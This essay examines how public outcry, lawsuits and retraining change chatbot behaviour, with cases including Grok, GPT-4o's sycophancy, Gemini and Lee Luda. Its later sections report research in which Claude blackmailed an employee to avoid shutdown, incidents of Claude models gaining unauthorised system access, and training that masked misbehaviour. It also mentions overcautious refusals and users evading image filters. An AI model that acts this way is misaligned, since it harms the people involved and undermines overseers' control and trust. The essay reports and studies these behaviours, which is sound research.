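Employees have leverage if they are hard to replace and act together. In 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, many employees threatened to leave. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI and copyright, recounts how Altman returned and the board lost the dispute. That dispute was over who would run the company, however, and no comparable revolt has followed a chatbot's offensive remarks. Linda Yaccarino announced her resignation as chief executive of X on 9 July 2025, the day after Grok praised Hitler, but she did not link the two. Devin Kim's account of xAI suggests that pressure from employees may often fail because the people most upset by a fault tend to work on safety, and a manager who thinks safety work is useless will not mind losing them.

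A business partner can turn thousands of complaints into one demand with a deadline, as Apple did when it threatened to remove Grok from its App Store. Partners in other industries also act on bad publicity. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer one week after American safety officials publicised violations there, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. One case can't show how much such publicity usually achieves, but there is a good study of the policy of publicising violations.

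### What press releases did for workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces in much of the United States. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not tell the public about the rule. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, treated the cutoff as close to a lottery, because a factory with a $41,000 penalty is probably about as dangerous as one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was much more likely to publicise the larger penalty.

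Johnson was mainly interested in neighbouring workplaces. OSHA sent its press releases to local newspapers and trade publications, so managers in the same sector and area were the most likely to read about them. He compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of a factory just above the cutoff with what they found at those near a factory just below it.

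Readers can reconstruct the main estimate from the figures in Johnson's appendix. Across 9,761 later inspections, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit when the original penalty was above the cutoff. But OSHA's offices applied the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of a press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per visit, a 73% drop from the average of 2.3.

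The evidence that violations fell is stronger than the evidence for how much they fell. The standard error is 0.64, so the data are reasonably compatible with anything from 0.4 fewer violations, a fall of about 19%, to 2.9 fewer. Johnson's most quoted comparison, that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match one press release, is even less certain. Johnson's 2017 draft reported the same 73% fall but equated a press release with "at least 40" inspections.

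Two other results help to explain why the publicity worked. Neighbouring workplaces cut the kinds of violation that the press release described and the kinds it didn't by the same amount, 0.22 per inspection. If managers had only been learning which rules OSHA was enforcing, we would expect larger cuts in the violations described. The effect also depended on unions. Within 10 kilometres, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection in counties with high union membership and had practically no effect in counties with low membership. Johnson attributes this to employers' fear of what workers will do with the information.

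Chatbot users are usually in a weaker position than workers. A woman whose photograph Grok has altered can't go on strike against xAI, and she may not even be its customer. An OSHA inspector also checked the facts against a written standard before the agency publicized them, whereas an outcry over a chatbot usually begins with a screenshot. OSHA kept inspecting, so a manager who made only cosmetic changes risked another visit.

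The evidence is also weakest on whether the offender itself improves, which is the question that matters most for Tay and Grok. Later inspections found 1.4 fewer violations at workplaces just above the cutoff than at those just below it, against an average of 2.5. But when Johnson excluded inspections triggered by a complaint, referral or accident, the difference shrank to 0.64 and could easily have been chance. His study is good evidence that shaming one company can improve others. If chatbot developers respond the same way, the main benefit of an outcry over Grok might be that Google and OpenAI test their own image tools more carefully, which would not make the news.

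### Companies that can afford to ignore their critics

Pressure should be weaker when one person controls the company. A falling share price threatens managers whom shareholders can dismiss, but Meta's other shareholders can't dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, because he controls the company through shares with extra votes. xAI was privately held during its scandals in 2025 and January 2026, so it had no public share price to fall.

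Pressure should also be weaker when customers can't easily leave. According to Johnson's draft, BP's sales volumes and margins fell significantly in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill. Drivers could punish BP simply by using another petrol station. People who leave X, by contrast, lose their followers there, and they still aren't protected from Grok, because anyone can upload their photographs.

A company's brand can also weaken the pressure. When xAI introduced Grok in November 2023, it advertised a chatbot with "a rebellious streak" that would answer "spicy questions" other systems refused. A customer who chose Grok for that reason may take an outcry as proof that the product works. Notoriety can even bring in money. On 9 January 2026, during the scandal over Grok's images, X began requiring a paid subscription to request images from the Grok account.

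The companies' records partly fit these expectations. Microsoft, which has widely dispersed shareholders and sells software to businesses and governments that want it to be uncontroversial and reliable, apologised for Tay within two days. While people were complaining about Grok's pictures, xAI answered reporters with "Legacy Media Lies". Other companies deny problems too. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classified responses to AI incidents using 9,705 entries from public databases, and had to add a category for avoidance and denial to an existing list. But xAI had reason to think that it could be rude without losing business or investment. On 14 July 2025, six days after Grok called itself MechaHitler, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. On 6 January 2026, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion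 from investors. Both deals went ahead despite the scandals, though they were presumably under way beforehand.

Concentrated ownership doesn't seem to make a company slower to act in an emergency. xAI stopped Grok's text replies on the day of the Hitler posts, whereas Microsoft took four days to limit Sydney after screenshots of its hostile replies began to spread. Microsoft also gained from notoriety, since some testers liked Sydney's eccentricity and the company was delighted to be annoying Google. Concentrated ownership may matter more when the owner dislikes the remedy, such as making Grok more cautious about giving offence.

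The comparison is also weak because the two companies differ in much more than ownership. Microsoft had spent years building a system for reviewing AI products, while xAI was new and had very few safety staff. Grok posts its replies in public, where people can find its faults more easily than in Bing's private chats. Musk's own opinions, rather than xAI's ownership structure, could explain much of what happened, since another controlling owner might have wanted a bland chatbot.

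Comparing Meta with xAI helps a little to separate these explanations. Zuckerberg's control of Meta is about as secure as Musk's control of xAI, yet Meta's Llama declined all the requests for humiliating pictures that Reuters reporters made in January 2026. This suggests that a company's permissiveness depends less on concentrated ownership than on what the owner wants the product to be. However, Meta is not especially cautious either, since Llama came second to last, just above Grok, in the Anti-Defamation League's test of how models handle antisemitism and extremism.

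### Suing the company from the start

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they also say that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about the chatbot's safety. OpenAI responded that it has built age-specific protections and will keep improving its safeguards.

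An outcry usually begins with something a chatbot wrote, which somebody then has to connect to a decision by the company. Eight U.S. states started with the company's decisions when they sued OpenAI. BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026) reports that they sued under consumer protection laws, so the main questions are how OpenAI built its product and what it told the public. The suits don't raise the question of whether ChatGPT itself can be blameworthy, but Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, still used language that blames the chatbot. She accused OpenAI of "lying to Iowans" and described ChatGPT as "pretending to be their fake friend", in a statement quoted by *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

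A lawsuit can force a company to do things it could refuse an angry public. If the cases go far enough, the states can demand internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath. This evidence could show whether the company knew about a fault before the public did and why it acted when it did. Outsiders have had to guess at both for most of the changes to Tay, Sydney and Grok. A judge can also order OpenAI to change ChatGPT and punish it for disobeying. Microsoft was free to loosen its limits on Bing within a week of imposing them, but a company under a court order has to ask the court first.

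The states want such orders, along with civil penalties and damages. Some of their demands go much further and would restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. It is hard to see how a state judge would decide whether OpenAI had shown this, since researchers don't agree on a test.

Lawsuits are slow, and companies often settle before trial, which can keep the documents out of public view, but the settlements can still be large. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta in 2023, and that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety by the time the eight states sued OpenAI. The group suing OpenAI is smaller and more partisan, as all of its attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans.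 A company in that position might reasonably expect to settle for less than Meta did.

The states' suits are also tied to public anger, since most attorneys general are elected and families had already brought dozens of private suits against OpenAI. The company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger guardrails and parental controls, in August 2026. Florida had become the first state to sue it two months earlier, and the other eight sued two months later. Florida's suit may have hastened the launch, but so may the private suits, the press coverage or the prospect of more states suing.

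A court order has to describe the behaviour it forbids. If a judge orders OpenAI to make ChatGPT less agreeable, somebody will have to decide how agreeable is too agreeable, and how to measure that in a model OpenAI may replace within months.

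## What happens when the public wants opposite things?

OpenAI had trouble deciding how agreeable ChatGPT should be well before any state sued over it. In April 2025, users complained that ChatGPT's main model, GPT-4o, flattered them absurdly. In August, when OpenAI replaced it with a less warm model, users demanded the old one back. OpenAI gave in within days both times. Whether giving in improves a chatbot depends on what the complainers want, and they seldom represent its users as a whole.

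### How user approval made GPT-4o a flatterer

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April fault arose. In one stage of training, OpenAI gives a model prompts, scores its replies with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

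An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 8 out of 10 on the company's main signal and 5 on user approval, while a gushing reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for only 60%, the gushing reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, although nobody has told the model to flatter. Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

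OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up data, the same kind of approval that had helped make the model flatter users. OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for this flattery, known technically as sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

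The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI wrote that it had spent the weekend monitoring usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but it did not specify how much the public complaints influenced its decision. They probably had a large influence, since the approval data had favoured the update.

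Users had therefore given OpenAI opposite feedback, some of it by clicking a button and some by complaining. The complaints were the better guide, because OpenAI acknowledged that the updated chatbot could fuel people's anger and urge them to act impulsively, which is dangerous when many people consult it about personal problems. The update also broke OpenAI's own rules. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, has an entire section against sycophancy.

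### The campaign to save GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. The outcry was unusual because the protesters loved the chatbot and blamed the company for removing it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) collected posts from the protest, including one that defended the replacement: "please don't hate the 5. It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy". Nearly half of the replies in the collection went to the accounts of OpenAI or its chief executive, Sam Altman.

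Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Posts that called the change "forced" or "imposed" were over three times as likely as most others to demand rights such as choice and consent, but there were only 31 such posts.

The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten busiest wrote 28% of them. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) counted 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts over a longer period, or about ten per account. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so roughly one account took part for every 80,000 users. Many others may have agreed without posting, but users who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag.

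We have unusually good evidence that the protest caused the restoration, because OpenAI (2026) gave the protest as its reason. The company wrote that it had heard "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users", its paying subscribers, who wanted more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone and adjust the warmth.

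Some of the complaints were about quality. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who had valued GPT-4o's criticism of fiction and found that GPT-5 only pretended to have read the story. Other protesters missed GPT-4o's manner, and in early 2026 many called its successors cold or soulless. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and found that the models' empathy had not changed.

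Some people at OpenAI thought the company should not have listened. Wu reports that an employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. According to VentureBeat, the reasoning behind such hostility was that the model had become so good at pleasing people that it led them to resist its retirement, and that their passion was evidence of the fault. Taken too far, this argument would let a company dismiss any customer who likes its product. But it identifies a real difficulty, because people have trouble noticing when a chatbot flatters them and may sincerely report that it is kind.

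Letting each user choose a tone works well when people disagree about matters of taste, such as how many emoji a chatbot uses, but less well when the people who choose the warmest setting are the ones it might harm. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. These were often the conversations that mattered most to the protesters, and the switching became another grievance.

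OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users began building their own versions. Wu found that posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement, at a higher level than in August, yet this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision, so the volume of protest was not enough by itself. OpenAI explained that the friendlier options were now in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate demand, because free users could not choose GPT-4o and OpenAI did not say whether its total included them.

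The campaign was still going in October 2026. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights. He compared this to sharing a cooked dish without the recipe. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can use two versions of GPT-4o until 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns.

### Gemini's pictures of people

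With GPT-4o, OpenAI could listen to people on each side in turn. Google, while guarding against an old fault, introduced a new one before anybody had complained. In February 2024, it added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that made pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing images that were plainly wrong about history. NDTV mentions female popes and Black Nazis, and Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that the images often played down or left out white people. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

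The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

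Raghavan's account is believable because it explains both the strange pictures and the refusals, and it is not flattering to Google. It also suggests why a company can't just do the opposite of what its critics dislike. If Google had removed the tuning, Gemini might have gone back to drawing every lawyer as a white man, and different people would have been right to complain. The model needed to distinguish open requests ("a lawyer") from those where the historical setting or the user's instructions determined who should appear ("a pope in 1500"), which takes more work than strengthening or weakening one tendency.

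Google took six months to bring back Gemini's pictures of people. In August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that the feature would return with a new image model, Imagen 3, first for paying subscribers writing in English. The company said that it had improved its tests and had people try to make the model misbehave. The announcement gave no figures on historical accuracy, so we can't tell from it how much the fault had diminished. Google also ruled out realistic pictures of identifiable people and any depiction of minors. Those limits have little to do with historical accuracy, but they would have prevented most of what Grok did to people's photographs in January 2026.

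The pause itself had a drawback that drew much less attention. For half a year, a teacher who wanted an ordinary picture of a family for a worksheet couldn't get one from Gemini.

### Grok's critics on both sides

Grok's loudest critic was also the owner of the company that makes it. Before July 2025, Elon Musk and his supporters were complaining that Grok was too "woke". In June, a user on X objected to Grok's statement that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly" than violence by the left, and Musk joined in. The Decoder notes that several studies support the statement, so Musk and the user were asking for a worse answer.

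That month Musk announced a rewrite of Grok and asked X users to send in "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true. Their suggestions included Holocaust denial and conspiracy theories, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). The responses illustrate the danger of asking a self-selected crowd what a chatbot should believe. In July, xAI changed Grok's instructions to make it less wary of political incorrectness, and within days Grok praised Hitler.

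The changes also had a broader effect that few users could have noticed. New York Times reporters used the system prompts that xAI had published at different times to recreate older versions of Grok, then asked them 41 political questions from an opinion research centre. By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, 2025). The method is imperfect because xAI also gave Grok instructions that were not in the published prompts, but the results suggest that xAI could push Grok in a general direction without controlling where each answer ended up.

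A year later, Grok's customers were complaining to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The magazine Gizmodo requested the complaints under freedom of information law, and the agency released 153 of the 873 that mentioned Grok. Novak (2026) described the released complaints in *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'* but could not verify them. Many were about subscriptions being hard to cancel, or about xAI reducing how much a subscriber could generate.

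Others wanted fewer restrictions. A customer in Minnesota wrote that Grok was blocking nearly every video request, including some it had accepted weeks earlier. A writer in New Jersey complained that it lectured the user about morality and refused to write a scene in which a character plans a kidnapping. Somebody in Texas wanted to make fully explicit, uncensored deepfakes. Other customers accused Grok of racial bias, and one alleged that it had produced disturbing pictures without being asked, including one of a child being harmed.

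Some of these demands conflict directly. If xAI grants the Texan's request, more people will appear in fake sexual pictures. The New Jersey writer's complaint is more reasonable, since crime fiction has to depict crimes. But the writer and the Texan might both describe their problem as censorship, and a company that only counts complaints by category would miss the difference.

We can't tell from the complaints which view is more common, because the FTC did not hand over most of them and we don't know how it chose the 153. A complaint can also mention Grok only because the person who wrote it had asked Grok whether somebody was a scammer. The complaints do show how much the problems people report depend on where they report them. People who feel cheated of $30 a month write to a consumer agency, while a woman whose photograph Grok has altered is more likely to post about it or go to a lawyer.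 An executive who reads only one of these sources will get a skewed picture of the product's problems.

### Lee Luda and the private messages

In South Korea, several groups with different complaints wanted much the same thing. The start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, or Iruda, a chatbot whose persona was a 20-year-old student, in December 2020. It attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month. It told one user it "really hates" lesbians and used a racial slur for Black people, according to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021). Some users were sexually harassing the bot, and others objected to how the company had obtained its training data.

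Scatter Lab's chief executive at first defended Luda. He predicted that it would "socialize in time", according to a Korea Herald headline listed in the AI Incident Database. Microsoft had similarly first described Tay as a machine that was still learning. Scatter Lab suspended Luda about 20 days after its launch, following a wave of complaints. On 15 January 2021, the company announced that it would discard the whole database and the model. A company official quoted in Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* gave users' concerns as the reason.

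The hateful replies also led to the discovery that Scatter Lab had mishandled people's messages. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, press reports about Luda prompted the country's privacy regulator to investigate. The regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion private messages from 600,000 users of two of its other apps, without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. Luda chose its replies from 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, so real people may have written some of its worst remarks. The company had also published 1,431 messages on GitHub that contained people's first names and locations.

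In April 2021, the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight violations of privacy law. That was roughly 15 cents for each person whose messages it had used. None of the fine was for hate speech. Users also brought a class action, and a Seoul court ruled on it in June 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal.

Scatter Lab relaunched Luda in October 2022 with a model that writes new sentences instead of reusing people's messages, which addressed a cause that the two faults shared. The company also removed identifying details from the training data and added penalties for abusive users and software to detect them. Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* reports that the company rated 99.56% of a random sample of Luda's replies as safe, against a target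 of 99%.

Scatter Lab's 99.56% safety rate is a measured result, which is more than Microsoft or xAI published after their scandals, but it still means that about one reply in 227 was unsafe. Some testers had more than 300 exchanges with Luda on their first day. If unsafe replies occur at random, someone who receives 300 replies has a 73% chance of seeing at least one unsafe one (1 − 0.9956³⁰⁰). How bad this is depends on what Scatter Lab counted as unsafe, which could be anything from a slur to a clumsy joke. There is no comparable figure for the first Luda, so we can't calculate how much the new version improved.

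### Faults that nobody screenshots

People are more likely to protest about something they can understand at a glance. A picture of a Black Nazi or a sentence praising Hitler fits in a screenshot and requires no explanation. Scatter Lab's use of private messages was harder to see, and the regulator had to investigate to establish its extent. The political drift in Grok's answers was just as hard to see. None of the 41 answers was likely to cause a scandal on its own, and the reporters found the pattern only by asking several versions the same questions.

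Flattery falls somewhere in between. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before April 2025, but users protested only when an update made the flattery ridiculous. A chatbot that agrees with people slightly too often might do more total harm because nobody would bother to post about it.

Public blame can easily lead a company to fix the wrong fault first. Imagine a chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day. If it produces a slur once in every ten million replies, it does so ten times a day, and any of these could make headlines. If it gives subtly bad medical advice once in every thousand replies, it does so 100,000 times a day. Most of the people who receive that advice will never find out it was bad, and those who do will probably think they were unlucky. A company that takes its priorities from social media will fix the slur first. This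 may sometimes be right, because a slur also harms people other than the user who receives it, but the company should know that it is leaving the larger problem unfixed.

Overcautious repairs are also easy to overlook. Few of the people who condemned Tay would have wanted its successor, Zo, to turn users away for mentioning a bar mitzvah. But people have little reason to share a dull refusal from a private chat, and Zo's faulty topic blocks caused no outrage like that over Tay.

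### What an outcry can find that a test misses

The best defence of public criticism is that it reveals faults no one thought to test for, because hundreds of millions of users will try things that a few hundred testers do not. In April 2025, millions of people found an OpenAI model unbearable, although it had done well in the company's automated tests and user trials. OpenAI concluded that "real-world use helps us spot problems". Google presumably tested Gemini's image generation too, but its staff evidently did not request enough pictures of popes to notice the problem.

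This defence supports paying attention to an outcry, but not necessarily doing what the critics want. Critics can be right that something is wrong without knowing how to fix it, as with Gemini. They can also be wrong about whether there is a fault, as when Musk's supporters objected to an accurate statement about political violence. It helps if the company has a written standard to check complaints against. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy, so OpenAI could tell from the complaints in April 2025 that its model was breaking a rule. No comparable rule settled how warm GPT-5 should be, and in August OpenAI was mostly responding to demand.

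The defence is also weaker when somebody inside the company had already noticed the problem. OpenAI's expert testers had sensed that something was off about the April update, but managers gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The company could have followed up on the testers' suspicion. Instead, the public confirmed it, after ChatGPT had spent several days encouraging people's bad ideas.

OpenAI promised afterwards to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also said it might let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback. Volunteers would at least know they were testing something, but they are likely to be enthusiasts. The users who tried the flattering update before its release had liked it, so OpenAI would have to ask volunteers more probing questions than whether they were pleased.

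## How far do the fixes reach, and how long do they last?

OpenAI stopped ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 by restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. This completely undid the bad update, but did nothing to prevent a later update from flattering users in some other way. A fix is more useful if it also covers similar faults and still works after the company replaces the model.

### Seven kinds of fix compared

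| Fix | Example | Does it cover similar faults? | Does it survive a new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Tay, 2016 | All of them, while the chatbot is off | No; a successor starts afresh |
| Limits on use | Bing's cap on turns, 2023 | Only those with the same trigger | Yes, until the company lifts them |
| Topic block | Zo, 2016 | Only those that involve the listed words | Yes, if the company keeps the list |
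| System prompt | Grok, 2025 | Some, if the model applies the instruction broadly | The wording does; its effect may change |
| Output filter | Announced for Grok, July 2025 | Those the filter recognises | Usually, because it is a separate program |
| Retraining | Luda's relaunch, 2022 | Depends on how varied the training is | Only if the developer repeats it |
| Release process | OpenAI's promises after April 2025 | Those the tests cover | Yes, if managers act on the results |

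Withdrawing a chatbot stops all of its faults, because nobody can use it any more. But switching off Tay did not reduce the risk from Microsoft's later chatbots, which ran on different models and went wrong in different ways.

Usage limits and topic blocks sit outside the model, so a company can put a new model behind them and keep the protection. They prevent a similar fault only if it has the same trigger. Bing's cap helped because Sydney turned hostile in long conversations, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot that insults people in its first reply. Blocking a word stops only people who use that word. Some users got around Grok's restrictions on bikini pictures by asking for towels instead. These fixes also annoy customers, so the company has a reason to remove them once the scandal passes.

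A system prompt can cover more cases than a list of words because the model interprets it. If xAI tells Grok not to take its opinions from Elon Musk, Grok may apply the instruction to questions nobody at xAI thought of. The company can paste the same sentence into the next model's prompt, but a model with different training may follow it too loosely or too strictly.

Prompt changes can also cause new problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced a month of complaints about Claude's worsening answers to three changes, including a system prompt edit intended to make Claude less wordy.

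An output filter keeps working after a change of model if the company connects it to every version of the product. A company can easily leave a gap, as xAI did when its restrictions on Grok's pictures worked better on X's public feed than in the private chatbot. A filter can also miss a known fault that appears in a new form. One that screened mainly for slurs might have passed Grok's false claim that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, because the sentence contains no offensive word.

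Retraining can correct a chatbot's behavior in situations that no filter covers. But a newly trained model has new weights, so it won't have the fix unless the developer trains it on the corrective examples too.

Pre-release tests work only if they cover the fault and somebody is willing to delay a launch. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both faults in documents about earlier models, so identifying them had not been enough to remove them.

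Scandals probably make pre-release testing look worse than it is, because the public sees only the faults that testing missed. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that when a company audits a system thoroughly before release, it often corrects faults before the public hears of them.

### Why a narrow correction may stay narrow

Fine-tuning makes good replies to a set of examples more likely, but quite different habits can produce those replies. Suppose a developer trains an image model to refuse 10,000 requests to put women in bikinis. The model might learn not to sexualise real people without their consent, or it might learn to refuse any request containing the word "bikini". Either habit would earn a perfect score on the training examples, so the model doesn't need to learn the broader one. The two habits would lead to different replies only on requests the developer left out, such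 as one to put a woman in a small towel.

Google's image search had a similar problem. The University of Washington (2015) reported that women made up 11% of the people in the top 100 image results for "CEO", although 27% of American chief executives were women. Google later appeared to correct this. In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, Feng and Shah tried slightly longer searches, such as "CEO United States", on Google and three other search engines. The University of Washington reported that Google's results for "CEO" now matched the real proportion of women, but adding "United States" brought up fewer women. Shah complained of a "whack-a-mole" approach of fixing one search term at a time. Outsiders can't tell whether Google deliberately adjusted only that term or made a broader change that didn't work well. Image search also differs from a chatbot because it ranks existing pictures,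 so the comparison is loose.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on language models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They used fictional dilemmas to test whether Claude would do something seriously wrong to achieve a goal. In one, an AI learns from emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Averaged over three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

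The first attempt trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, and it cut the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

That last figure makes the fix look more complete than it was. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit for a wider range of misbehaviour, and found that training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour there. They call such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without making it much smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had received this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

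Training the model to give advice worked better. In these examples a user faces the dilemma, and the AI helps them think it through in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice improved the original test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the model also did better on the wider audit. The improvement depended largely on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left that step out, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, barely less than before any of this training.

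They attribute the original fault mainly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools for sending emails or changing files. When a scenario gave the model tools and a dramatic plot, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in its initial training, including science fiction about treacherous AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is consistent with this explanation.

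A similar gap might explain how a few lines about tone and political correctness led Grok to praise Hitler in July 2025. If xAI had trained Grok to reject Nazi material mainly when users asked about it directly, the training might not have covered hostile threads whose mood Grok was supposed to match. xAI has published too little about Grok's training for outsiders to check this.

The benefits of broader training can also last through further training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a small model on documents about the constitution, and the improvement remained after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good replies. This is encouraging for updates to an existing model, but it doesn't show what happens when the developer starts again with a new one. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt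 different values, depending on documents they were trained on beforehand. A developer that reuses last year's corrective examples on a new model may therefore get a narrower correction.

All of this work comes from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. The faults studied are mostly harmful actions in invented workplaces, which may respond to training differently from offensive remarks. Anthropic's staff are also less optimistic than *Teaching Claude Why* might suggest. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Anthropic had used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every new model since Claude Opus 4.5. Broader training seems clearly better than training on the test, but still not good enough.

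Even when retraining stops a behaviour, the model may still contain the knowledge behind it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined methods meant to make a model unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of them appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Narrow repairs may soon take much less human work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes giving Claude ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and privacy violations, to fix one at a time without human help. Claude improved the target test scores for all ten. But Kutasov and colleagues' narrow training also improved its target score, so a company would need a separate audit before relying on such results.

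### The companies that *Gender Shades* named

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of criticised and uncriticised companies is several years old and concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three such products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. Their audit, *Gender Shades*, used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to balance men and women and lighter and darker skin. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. Error rates for each product's worst and best groups differed by 20.8 percentage points for Microsoft, 33.7 for Face++ and 34.4 for IBM.

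Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. IBM released a new version within about two months. Microsoft and Megvii did so within about six.

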